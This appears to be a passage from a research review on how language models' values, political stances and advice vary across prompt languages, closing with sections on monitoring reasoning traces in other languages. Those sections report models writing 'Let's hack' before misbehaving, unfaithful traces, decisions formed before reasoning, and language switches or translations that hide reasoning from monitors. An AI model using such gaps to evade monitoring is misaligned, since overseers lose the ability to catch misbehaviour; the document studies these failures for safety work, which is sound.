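A high correlation can also hide reversals. Suppose a model gives a definite verdict on 100 stories and condemns 50 of them in each of two languages. If three verdicts change to condemnation and three change the other way, the correlation is 0.88, the same as the average in the experiment, yet six people would get the opposite verdict. A uniform shift doesn't affect correlation either, so a model that was 10 points harsher on every story in German would still have a correlation of 1. The average difference of 0.10 could come from a small change on every story or from complete reversals on a tenth of them.

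### What a fair comparison needs

Cross-language tests should use human translations where possible, because machine translations can make languages look more alike than they are. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models the same questions in human and machine translation. The models scored higher on the machine translations in all 23 combinations of test and language. On a reading test, average accuracy was 98.8% in English, 97.7% with machine translations and 94.1% with human ones. *mmPISA-bench* (2026), which covers 43 languages, likewise found that accuracy was no lower on machine translations and sometimes slightly higher.

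Du and colleagues suggest that machine translations stay closer to the English source and are easier for models to process. These tests measured accuracy, but the same closeness could also make moral judgments more similar. Huang and colleagues used machine-translated stories, and no native speaker reviewed the Korean and French ones, so the correlation of 0.88 may be somewhat higher than it would be for stories written by native speakers. A second independent translation also helps show whether a difference depends on how the text was translated. When *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) retranslated a political questionnaire, 12 of 13 reliable differences between languages remained and six new ones appeared.

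Every question also needs to be tested in each language with both wordings and every order of the options, even if the average is stable. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), using one fixed order changed the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points, but 7.8% of items switched between "unknown" and a definite answer depending on the order. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, reviews the possible remedies and concludes that changing the order is the only workable one when outsiders can reach a model only through a company's online service.

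Finally, researchers should repeat the test within one language to see how often the answer changes between runs. Suppose a model condemns the narrator of a borderline story in 80% of runs, whatever the language. Two runs will then disagree 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.2, doubled because either run can be the one that condemns). If the English and Chinese verdicts also differed 32% of the time, that would be no evidence of a language effect on that story. When Huang and colleagues ran the same free-sentence prompt three times, the verdicts differed for only 2.5% of plain questions, but many of their stories were clear-cut. Rewording a question within one language provides another baseline. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) measured consistency across both paraphrases and translations.

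Few experiments meet all these conditions. Labat and colleagues used human-translated survey questions and tested every order of the answer options, but they used only one wording of each question. Huang and colleagues varied the wording and order and repeated some prompts, but relied on machine translation.

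## How far values, politics and advice vary between languages

Language changes a model's answers to some questions about values and barely affects others, even when researchers average over the order and labels of the options. Labat and colleagues found both patterns in the same models. Their questions came from the European Values Study, an opinion survey that human translators had already translated into Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. The models answered with a letter or a number, so only the prompt changed language.

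Researchers asked more than thirty models 10 questions, then asked 14 more questions of the models that had answered consistently enough, meaning that their most common answer to a question made up over 40% of their answers on average, twice the rate expected from random choice. Each model was given every question in 5,760 versions, which combined 120 orders of the five options, eight languages, two kinds of label and three ways of ending the prompt.

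Only seven models passed, all of them post-trained and with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The most consistent, Llama 3.1 70B, gave its most common answer 59% of the time, or 77% when the researchers merged "strongly agree" with "agree" and did the same for disagreement. The table shows in how many of the eight languages each of three models mostly agreed, was mostly neutral or mostly disagreed:

| Statement | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Mistral Nemo |
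|---|---|---|---|
| Employers should prefer men to women | 0 / 0 / 8 | 0 / 0 / 8 | 0 / 0 / 8 |
| Same-sex couples make equally good parents | 8 / 0 / 0 | 8 / 0 / 0 | 8 / 0 / 0 |
| Children have a duty to care for ill parents | 8 / 0 / 0 | 5 / 2 / 1 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| People need a job to develop their talents | 7 / 0 / 1 | 3 / 4 / 1 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Work should come before leisure | 2 / 3 / 3 | 0 / 3 / 5 | 5 / 1 / 2 |
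| Having children is a duty to society | 1 / 1 / 6 | 1 / 0 / 7 | 3 / 1 / 4 |

To measure how much the language matters, Labat and colleagues calculated the mutual information between language and answer. This is the drop in uncertainty about the answer, in bits, once one knows the language of the question:

information = *H*(answer) − *H*(answer, given the language)

Here *H* is the same entropy measure used to score how evenly a feature spreads over languages. It would be 1 bit for a model that always agreed in four languages and always disagreed in the other four, because the language would determine the answer, and 0 for a model that agreed at random half the time in every language. The seven models averaged 0.19 to 0.35 bits over the 24 questions. The statement about jobs and talents had the highest average, at 0.56 bits, and the one about preferring men had the lowest, at 0.12.

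Labat and colleagues conclude that language is more informative about the answer than any other change to the prompt. That ranking depends on an adjustment for the number of possible values, which favours language (8 values) over the order of the options (120). Without the adjustment, measured in bits, the order was slightly more informative than the language in four of the seven models. Language does affect the answer, but for these models the effect is about as large as that of shuffling the options.

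The statements on which answers agreed across languages were also those on which the models agreed with each other, and most of them concern discrimination or the environment. Labat and colleagues suggest that post-training may explain this, because developers train models to avoid harming people and the environment but pay less attention to work ethic and family duty. The magazine The Argument found the same agreement on gender using questions from the World Values Survey. Models strongly disagreed that a son's education should come before a daughter's when asked in Hindi, Arabic, Chinese, English, French or Spanish, although many people around the world would agree.

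### Newer models and harder dilemmas

A forum post from March 2026, *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, tested four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Each prompt asked for a score from 0 to 100 for how important and positive a topic is for society. Only the prompt language varied, across four languages, and each average came from 20 answers.

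Arabic prompts generally lowered the scores for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and raised those for Islam, Christianity and religion in general. Scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech changed little, much like the stable questions in the European survey. Chinese prompts produced relatively high scores for homosexuality in GPT-5.4 and Opus, so the scores did not simply track local opinion.

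The scores varied more between languages in the two larger models, with an average standard deviation of 6.0 for GPT-5.4 and 6.9 for Opus, compared with 4.2 for each of the smaller ones. With so few topics, this difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.12). Sonnet gave nearly every topic 60 to 70 points, except in Hindi, where it refused to answer all 20 times. According to the post, the translations are imperfect and a single number is a crude summary of a judgment. The question also combines importance with approval, so a model could give a topic a lower score simply because the topic matters less in public life.

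*One Model, Many Morals* used full dilemmas instead of topics. Its researchers gave 13 open models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, moral questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models had to reason step by step in the language of the prompt, so the prompt language and the reasoning language changed together. In one set of dilemmas, people had given their own judgments in each of the six languages. The researchers compared the models' choices with the majority view among speakers of the same language, using the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that reaches 1 for a perfect match:

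| English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

If models adopted the values of each language's speakers, their scores should be roughly equal across languages. The researchers infer that models respond differently in each language without adapting to the people who speak it. However, random guessing between two equally common answers would score about 0.5. The Hindi score of 0.32 therefore suggests that the models often picked the same option regardless of the dilemma, or failed to give a usable answer, rather than that they hold different values in Hindi.

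The written arguments varied less between languages than the verdicts did. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B label the ethical approach in arguments by Qwen3.5 27B, one of the strongest models. Weighing consequences was the most common approach in five languages, with 38% to 56% of the labels. The exception was Hindi, where duty was most common, at 38%. An expert also labeled 40 of the arguments, and the results were close to the automatic labels. In the paternity dispute, by contrast, the arguments changed along with the verdict. But labels this broad could miss such a change, since an argument about equality and one about loyalty may both appeal to consequences.

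The researchers also searched the training data of another model, OLMo 2, for word sequences that appeared in its answers. The matching web pages were in the language of the answer 97% of the time for English, 89% for Chinese and 85% for Spanish, but a search for identical wording almost inevitably finds pages in the same language. Only about 3% of the words in the English answers matched training text, and the share was similarly low in the other languages, so the models were not copying moral judgments from their training data.

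### Three answers about politics

Studies of political opinion disagree about whether language matters. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) found that prompt language explains about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. They gave 11 models prompts in 16 languages on 14 topics, including immigration, democracy and public transport, but did not specify the answer language.

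For each combination of model, language and topic, the model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten meant to be neutral. Separate embedding models turned each passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to separate the passages for from the passages against, and used it to place the neutral ones on a scale from −1 (like the case against) to +1 (like the case for). The average position of the ten neutral passages is what they call the neutral point. This is how much each factor contributed to the variation:

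| Source of variation | Share of systematic variation | Share of all variation |
|---|---|---|
| Language, alone or combined with topic | 62% | 7.4% |
| Topic | 26% | 3.1% |
| Model, alone or in combination | 12% | 1.4% |
| Passages from the same model, language and topic | – | 88.0% |

The last row is by far the largest. Each passage came from a differently worded prompt, and the wording affected the result more than language, topic and model combined. Language matters much more than the model, but neither would predict the slant of a single passage well.

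Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, found almost no effect of language. They asked models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting advice websites, which match voters to parties. Each prompt and its short answer were in the same language, which was English, German, French, Spanish or Italian. Six of the 15 models gave answers stable enough to compare.

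The models' overall left-right position did not differ significantly between English and any of the four other languages, while many of the models differed from each other. On individual issues, the clearest exception was the environment, where answers in German, Spanish and Italian favoured protection more than those in English did.

Matching opinions across languages could be a coincidence, so Weeber and colleagues tested whether changing two small models' opinions in English also changed them in other languages. Using statements from English-language party manifestos, they trained one version of each model to prefer left-wing responses and another to prefer right-wing ones. The answers shifted in all five languages, by nearly the same amount on most issues. This is strong evidence that these models' political opinions are shared across Western languages, because only the English answers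 should have shifted if the opinions were separate for each language.

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reached a result between the two. They gave eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models the Political Compass Test, whose 62 statements place people on an economic and a social axis, each running from −10 to +10. They prompted the models in 14 languages and read the answers from the probabilities of the option labels, so only the prompt language varied.

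Changing the language typically moved a model's position by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Whatever the language, a model told to answer as a left-wing libertarian usually landed closer to that corner than to the authoritarian right, so the overall arrangement of positions held. Debevc and colleagues describe the language shifts as measurement drift rather than separate political cultures.

They also show how such a test can mislead. With the options in their standard order, a model that always chose the first one would score 0.0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, which looks clearly authoritarian. Averaging over different orders removes this error, but it also places random answers exactly at the centre. The smallest Gemma model scored there in every condition because it hardly responded to the content of the statements, and a reader could easily mistake this for moderation.

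### Why the political studies disagree

The studies conflict partly because the effect of language varies by topic. A shift to the left on the environment and an equal shift to the right on crime cancel in an overall score. Amayuelas and colleagues found that language alone accounted for only 1.0% of all variation, while its combination with topic accounted for 6.4%. By topic, language explained between 2.8% (renewable energy) and 11.4% (democracy) of the variation. Weeber and colleagues likewise found no overall difference but a clear one on the environment, so the two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest.

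The choice of languages probably matters too. English, German, French, Spanish and Italian have plenty of training text and similar political debates, while the 16 languages include Thai, Swahili and Arabic. But distance from English can't be the whole explanation, because Debevc and colleagues found that Persian, Bulgarian and Slovenian changed the results about as much as French and German did.

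The measures also capture different things. Weeber and colleagues compared answers with fixed statements, whereas the neutral point depends on what else the model writes in the same language. On a hypothetical common scale of political slant, a model's English case for a policy might sit at +10, its case against at −10 and its neutral text at 0, halfway between them. In Thai, the case for and the neutral text might have the same scores, but the case against might be milder, at −4. The halfway point would then be +3, so the neutral text would appear to lean against the policy. The classifier is more complicated than this arithmetic, but its neutral point shifts in the same way.

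Amayuelas and colleagues found that the cases against a position were more hedged than the cases for it in every language. If the amount of hedging differs between languages, the neutral point could move while the neutral passages stay the same, and a user who asked only for a neutral article would not notice.

Their measure also leaves out any lean that affects all three kinds of passage equally. A model that writes everything further to the left gets the same neutral point as one that doesn't, which may be why the choice of model seems to matter so little. Huang and colleagues, who compared answers to fixed moral questions, found larger differences between models than between languages.

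Translation is another possible cause. All 11 models received the same translated phrases, and an average of ten models predicted the pattern of the eleventh fairly well (a correlation of 0.61). Amayuelas and colleagues treat this as a sign that the effect isn't specific to one developer, but a slanted translation of "gender policies" would also push every model in the same direction. As a partial check, they replaced a word in the prompt with a synonym in the same language, such as "about" with "regarding". This moved the neutral point by 0.16 units, compared with 0.28 for changing the language and 0.09 for changing the model. Translation would have to matter much more than the choice of synonym to explain the whole effect. A second set of translations would settle the question, but they did not have one.

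A separate comparison found a bias that hardly depends on the model or the language. Another model judged whether requests for and against the same position received equally good help. It rated 14.5% of 12,318 pairs as uneven, most often on gender, immigration and climate change. The uneven pairs favoured the case for the position 11.5 times as often as the case against it. Two other judges were more lenient or about equally strict, but the pairs they rated as uneven were most often on the same three topics and also mostly favoured the case for the position.

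### Answers about China

Language has a clearer effect on answers about a particular country's government. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, asked commercial models about China's leaders, institutions and political system in Chinese and in English. They translated each pair of answers into one language, and nine research assistants chose the answer more favourable to the Chinese government without knowing which prompt had produced it. For GPT-3.5, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%, as expected by chance.

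The prompt and the answer changed language together in this test. The 75.3% is also only a measure of how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much, so many small differences could produce it. When a language model judged the answers, the figure was 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus of the time. The results were similar for questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

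Waight and colleagues trace the difference to state media in the training data. They collected about 730,000 articles from newspapers and an official app that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, and searched for long matching passages in CulturaX, a public training collection with 189 million Chinese documents. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%, which is 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% matched. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would leave most of the matching documents in.

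Companies don't publish their training data, so the researchers looked for traces of it in the models. They gave commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media, and the models completed 3% to 10% of them. The models completed these phrases at least as often as common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web, which suggests that their training data included state media articles or copies of them.

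To test whether such text can change a model's opinions, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2 on Chinese documents. After 6,400 state-scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers to questions about China asked in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, but after 64,000 scripted articles it said that China is a democratic country.

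The effect spread most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, and less to Korean. Traditional Chinese shares the most tokens with the simplified Chinese of the articles, followed by Japanese and then Korean. The effect was smaller in English. The influence of Chinese training therefore depended partly on the language, whereas English training moved opinions almost uniformly across five Western languages in the experiment by Weeber and colleagues. Llama 2's earlier training data contained very little Chinese, which may have left its Chinese and English less closely linked than the languages in that experiment.

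This experiment shows that state media can cause such a shift, but not how much of the shift in commercial models is due to state media. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the same researchers, notes that recently added documents influence a model more strongly than older ones. Even without state control, Chinese writing might be more favourable to China, because people often write more warmly about their own country. The stronger effect of scripted articles suggests that this is not the full explanation.

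If state control matters, the pattern should also appear in other countries. Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its main language's speakers. The less free a country's press, the more often answers in its main language were more favourable to those in power than answers in English. Where the press was freest, local-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones or slightly less so. Good Authority reports the same pattern for the newer GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

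A correlation across countries can have other causes. Some of the countries with the least free press, such as Turkmenistan and Tajikistan, also have languages with little training text. A model that writes these languages poorly might give blander answers, which could look more favourable to a government than detailed criticism in English. A lack of training text can't explain the results in Chinese, which has plenty.

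NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found that 11 chatbots repeated false pro-China claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% of the time in English (Lin and Blachez, 2026, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*). The audit used only ten claims, so the size of the gap is uncertain. NewsGuard attributes the gap to the Mandarin sources that the chatbots draw on. If those include web pages that a chatbot looks up while answering, cleaner training data alone would not remove it.

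The developer's home country can also affect a model's answers. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that the home country influences the training data, supported languages and moderation rules, so its effect is hard to separate from that of language. Waight and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing the same American model in two languages.

### Warmth and rigour in everyday conversations

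Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) examined 309,815 real conversations in which users asked its model Claude for something subjective, such as feedback or personal advice. The sample covered three versions of Claude and the 20 most common languages on its website, with about 5,000 conversations for each combination of version and language. The user's language and the language of the reply normally changed together, so the study can't separate their effects.

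In each conversation, Claude labelled which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, its own replies had expressed. The researchers condensed these values into four axes, based on which ones tended to appear together. They adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, so that if Hindi speakers asked for more emotional support, for example, that alone would not make Claude look warmer in Hindi.

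| Axis | Leans most to the first side | Leans most to the second side |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Arabic | English |
| Warmth or rigour | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth or brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candour or execution | Dutch | Indonesian |

Replies differed most between languages in warmth and rigour. Replies in Hindi and Arabic were more polite and playful and more often affirmed the user's ideas, while those in English and Russian more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Anthropic points out that two people who asked for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could get different impressions of its quality.

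The four axes capture only 15% of the variation in the values that Claude expressed. For scale, Opus 4.7 was 0.24 standard deviations towards caution on the first axis, and Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 towards deference. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random conversation with Opus would be more cautious than a random one with Sonnet about 61% of the time. Anthropic calls these differences small compared with those between conversations, and a user would probably notice them only over many exchanges.

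Some of the warmth may also come from the languages themselves. Hindi and Arabic have set polite phrases that a considerate writer would use in any reply, and Claude could have labelled them as warmth even where the assessment was the same. Comparing how often Claude told users that a plan had a serious flaw would better test whether its judgment changed. The adjustments can't remove every difference between users, who may vary in age, profession or country as well as language. Anthropic doesn't know what causes the variation or how much of it is desirable.

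### The quality of advice

The advice models give often differs between languages in quality as well as tone. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 questions of the kind people ask chatbots about health, business and education, with no reference to any culture. They asked five small and medium-sized models these questions in English, Chinese, Brazilian Portuguese, Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew, and the models answered in the language of the question. Each model answered every question ten times in each language, and another model, Cohere's Command A, scored the answers out of 5.

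All five models did best in English, and their answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in the other three languages. The study's test statistics suggest that language accounted for roughly 51% to 77% of the variation in how each model's 1,200 answers ranked, depending on the model. Much of this variation could come from one or two languages that a model can barely write. The larger of two Cohere models had smaller gaps between languages, so the results may not apply to the best commercial models.

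The judge might have preferred English, so Jain and Chopra translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still scored higher, even though the judge now read them in Hindi. This suggests the gap in scores came from the content of the advice, not the language the judge read it in.

The answers also assumed different cultural settings. After translating them all into English, the researchers asked a model to classify each one's context as Western, Indian, Chinese, African, Latin American or Jewish, and its choice usually matched the original language. This difference can help someone in India who wants advice on starting a business and needs Indian rules, but a Hindi speaker in London might get those rules when they need British ones.

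## What a monitor can learn from a trace in another language

The case for monitoring reasoning traces rests on a limit in how language models compute. Within a single step, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a late layer's result can reach an early layer only if the model writes a token and reads it back. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any long chain of reasoning has to pass through the trace, and that humans can understand the trace by default. Models also tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. In tests, some models wrote "Let's hack" before misbehaving. A monitor can flag such passages so that developers can block or review the response.

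OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring a model's reasoning traces as potentially far more effective than watching its actions and outputs alone. However, Korbak and colleagues call traces incomplete, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) says only that traces often correlate with a model's high-level reasoning.

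*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lists three ways that monitoring a trace can fail: the trace can lack the necessary information, present it in a form that readers can't easily follow, or present it clearly to a monitor that still makes the wrong prediction. A developer who monitors a model in twelve languages needs to avoid all three failures in each language, but most of the evidence comes from English.

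### Cutting and altering the trace

A trace is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they change the trace and see whether the answer changes. If the model gives the same answer after they delete half of the steps in the trace, it probably didn't need those steps.

Zhao and colleagues did this with the same mathematics traces that they had swapped between languages. They either removed a third of the trace or changed a number in its last sentence. For example, a trace might correctly work out a price of 18 dollars, and the researchers would change the final 18 to 25. These are some results for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model:

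| Language | Answers that repeated the false number | Share of accuracy lost without the last third |
|---|---|---|
| English | 12% | 27% |
| German | 43% | 35% |
| French | 46% | 26% |
| Japanese | 57% | 34% |
| Chinese | 59% | 16% |
| Swahili | 60% | 43% |
| Thai | 61% | 25% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models rely more on their traces in languages other than English. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the false-number test supports this, but the deletion test doesn't, since English falls in the middle of the range. The pattern also depends on the model. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter version repeated the false number 56% of the time in English, well within its range for other languages. Two Qwen3 models repeated it at most 10% of the time in any language, except that the larger one did so 20% of the time in Telugu.

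The test counts a model as faithful if it repeats a false number, even though all the earlier steps still lead to 18. A model that answers 25 has followed the last line and ignored the reasoning before it. The test therefore shows that the text affects the answer, but it doesn't show whether the reasoning does, which is what a monitor needs to know.

Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, made a subtler change. They gave four small models the same multiple-choice exam questions in eight languages and had another model replace one word of each trace with its opposite. They then measured how far the probability of the original answer fell, with *z* for the probability before the change and *z*′ for the probability after it:

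drop = log *z* − log *z*′

A fall from 90% to 45% and a fall from 40% to 20% both give 0.69. This makes languages easier to compare, because models start out less sure of their answers in some languages than in others.

On subjects such as medicine and religion, the altered word lowered the probability by more than about 1% for only 4% of English answers, but for 35% of Yoruba answers. Resck and colleagues suggest that a model which can recall a fact ignores the mistake, while a model that can't recall it has to follow its own reasoning. In mathematics and logic, where the model has to work out the answer in any language, the altered word affected more answers in low-resource languages but affected each one less, so average reliance stayed about the same.

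Counts of changed answers show the same contrast. Among the factual questions that a model answered validly in both languages, the mistake changed only the Yoruba answer 80 times and only the English answer 9 times. For mathematics and logic questions, the counts were 73 and 40.

The models produced a usable trace and answer for 97% of the English questions but only 35% of the Yoruba ones, so the Yoruba traces in the study may be unusual. The difference between the two kinds of question also shrank in stricter checks and was no longer statistically significant in three of them. On factual questions, though, reliance still rose in nearly every check.

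Resck and colleagues conclude that monitoring may be most informative in the languages where researchers have tested it least. But they add that a trace can drive an answer and still omit other influences on it. Changing a word in the trace can therefore show that the text affects the answer, but not that the trace is complete.

### Answers that form before the trace ends

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* measures how early the right answer becomes available. The researchers stopped traces in 11 languages at regular points, starting before the first sentence, and asked for the answer immediately. They also checked whether the right answer already appeared in the visible part, since the model could then simply copy it. Their latent reasoning score is:

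score = average over *r* of *a*(*r*) × (1 − *g*(*r*))

Here *a*(*r*) is the share of problems the model gets right after reading a fraction *r* of the trace, and *g*(*r*) is the share of those right answers that the visible text already contains. If a model gets 60% of problems right halfway through, and the text already contains the answer in a quarter of those cases, that point contributes 45% to the average.

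On school mathematics, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.53 in English, 0.51 in German, 0.45 in Chinese and 0.30 in both Swahili and Telugu. With no trace, it still solved about a fifth of the problems in English, French and Chinese. On competition problems, the score fell to 0.06 in English and 0.04 or less in every other language, partly because the model solved fewer of them.

Some early answers come from memory. The researchers took problems that the model could solve without a trace and changed one number in each, which should have changed the answer. The model still gave the old answer at least once in ten attempts for 32% of these problems in English and 37% in Swahili. These figures are upper limits, because about a tenth of the edits left the right answer unchanged.

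When the researchers used the logit lens to track the correct number through the layers, its rank rose in much the same way in all 11 languages. They also compared each hidden state with the state at the same point in the English trace. German and Chinese states were closer to English than Swahili and Telugu states, and German states were almost as close when the answer was wrong as when it was right. The researchers conclude that latent reasoning follows a path centred on English, especially in high-resource languages.

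The hidden-state comparison is better evidence than the rankings. The answers are numerals, which look the same in every language, so similar rankings could come from different steps. But even if the hidden states are similar, the languages could share a process that doesn't originate in English.

For monitors, task difficulty may matter more than language. Much of a German trace may come after the model has found the answer if the problem is easy, but Korbak and colleagues argue that the model needs the written steps on a hard problem. Training also matters. Nemotron-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, scored only 0.11 on school mathematics in English because it tended to write the answer in the first fifth of the trace and then keep going. A monitor can see when an answer appears early like this.

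### Decisions that precede their reasons

A model may decide whether to refuse a request before it writes any reasoning. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested four open reasoning models on thousands of harmful and harmless requests. A simple classifier used the hidden state at the first token of the trace to predict whether the model would refuse. With refusals and other replies weighted equally, its accuracy was 76% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing.

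The researchers then stopped each trace at several points and sampled eight replies from each. With *q* for the share of replies that refuse, they measured how much the outcome still varied:

variation = 4*q*(1 − *q*)

This measure is 1 when half of the replies refuse and 0.19 when 5% or 95% refuse. After the first fifth of the trace, its average was already below 0.2 in all four models. Some traces later switched between arguments for refusal and for compliance, but 71% to 92% of these switches had no significant effect on the outcome. Ri and colleagues conclude that the reasoning mostly rationalises a decision the model has already made.

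This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that the reasoning language changes moral verdicts, but the sizes of the two effects overlap. Turning reasoning on changed the usual decision for 3% to 30% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request, and changing the reasoning language flipped 12% to 32% of the verdicts on Reddit stories. The family quarrels in those stories are also probably closer calls than most requests in a safety test.

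A trace can also determine a decision in its opening sentences. Ri and colleagues kept the opening of each trace fixed and varied what followed, so their result gives little evidence about the effect of a different opening. If a Chinese trace begins by mentioning loyalty to the family, for example, those first sentences could determine the model's verdict, and the model would use the remaining paragraphs only to justify it.

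It is also possible that the request to reason in Chinese changes the verdict by itself and the written reasoning has no effect. The model reads that request before it starts the trace, so its hidden states may already favour a different verdict before it writes the first token. Ernie's results fit this explanation, since its verdicts on Chinese dilemmas changed with the instruction even though the language of its reasoning did not.

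An experiment could separate these explanations by using one prompt that doesn't specify a language and writing the first few words of the trace in either English or Chinese. The hidden states before those words would be identical, so any difference in the verdicts would have to come from the text of the trace.

A rationalisation can still help a monitor. If a trace about the paternity dispute contains a defence of the parents, a reader can predict the verdict from it, even if the model chose its side before writing the trace. But the reader can't conclude that loyalty was the reason for the verdict, or that the verdict would change if someone removed that argument.

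### Reading a trace in an unfamiliar language

Korbak and colleagues' statement that humans can understand a trace by default is true only of humans who know its language. *mmPISA-bench*, which uses school exam questions, includes a case where the reader's knowledge of the language would matter. The prompt told Claude to reason inside a pair of tags. One Kazakh question asked which comments in an online forum dealt with a user's question about giving aspirin to a chicken. In one run, Claude reasoned about the comments in Russian and added Kazakh words for "yes" and "no". In another run with the same settings, it reasoned in Kazakh. Both runs gave the same answers.

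The researchers noticed the switch because one of them is fluent in Kazakh and Russian, and they warn that similar behaviour could go unseen in other languages. A language identifier can flag a Russian sentence in a Kazakh conversation, but it can't check whether the Russian reasoning is sound or fits the Kazakh question. The examples don't show how often Claude switches languages.

Translating a trace so that a monitor can read it can also change its meaning, as even these short examples show. Kazakh verbs don't indicate gender, but Russian past-tense verbs do. In the Russian trace, Claude used a masculine verb for a commenter called Moldir, which is usually a woman's name. In a trace for another question, it translated a Kazakh word for cliffs as "caves" in English. Neither change affected the answer, but a monitor who reads only Russian or English could not tell that anything had changed.

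A translator can also make a trace look better than it is. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) had a model translate test answers into Chinese and instructed it to preserve every factual, mathematical and formatting error, because a translation that repaired a bad answer would spoil the test. Monitoring carries the same risk, since the odd step a translator smooths over may be the one worth noticing. Kirouane and Petrocheilos saw the same smoothing in Greek translations.

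Translation may distort moral reasoning more than mathematics. An equation usually survives translation, but a Chinese phrase about duty to one's family could become "respect", "obedience" or "loyalty" in English, and each suggests a different reason for the verdict. Keeping the original beside the translation would let a bilingual reviewer check the passages the monitor flagged, but wouldn't help with those it missed.

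A trace's readability score depends partly on how well the rater reads the language. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model rate each trace for legibility and for coverage, meaning how much of the necessary reasoning it includes. A low rating for a Yoruba trace may mean that the trace is confused or that the rater reads Yoruba badly.

### Judging the same text in two languages

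Many monitors are themselves language models, so a change of language can affect their judgment too. Yin tested this with 419 pairs of answers to instructions, where one answer in each pair was objectively better. Four models judged every pair in English, in Chinese and in a mixture of both. Compared with English, the change of language altered 10.7% to 14.4% of their preferences:

| Judge | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Chinese | Preferences that changed |
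|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 14.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 14.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 11.1% |

Swapping the order of the two answers changed Claude Haiku's preference in 13.6% of the English cases and DeepSeek's in 9.3%, nearly as often as switching to Chinese did. Much of the change between languages could therefore be general instability. But instability alone wouldn't make all four judges less accurate in Chinese. The translations may explain part of that loss. Yin checked them with automatic tests for problems such as missing text and changed numbers, but these tests can't detect a subtle change of meaning.

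When Yin showed the judges a good answer in English beside its Chinese translation, they called it a tie 82% to 98% of the time. Otherwise they chose the Chinese version more often, so they didn't simply favour English.

In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) found the opposite preference. They gave seven judges exam questions in 15 languages and asked them to pick the correct answer from two. When only one answer was in English, most judges tended to prefer it, and the language of the answers mattered more than the language of the question. The two answers differed in content and the languages included Swahili and Yoruba, whereas Yin compared equivalent answers in two languages that models know well. A judge that can't tell which answer is right may choose the one in the language it reads best.

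When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in African ones. Two of the judges did little better than chance in Swahili and Yoruba. A monitor that reads traces in those languages might be just as unreliable, though choosing the better of two exam answers is a different task from spotting bad intentions in a trace.

It also isn't clear whether a monitor would be too harsh and raise false alarms, or too lenient and miss misbehaviour. Zhou and colleagues cite several studies in which model judges gave lower scores to text in low-resource languages, while Resck and colleagues cite one in which the judges were more lenient.

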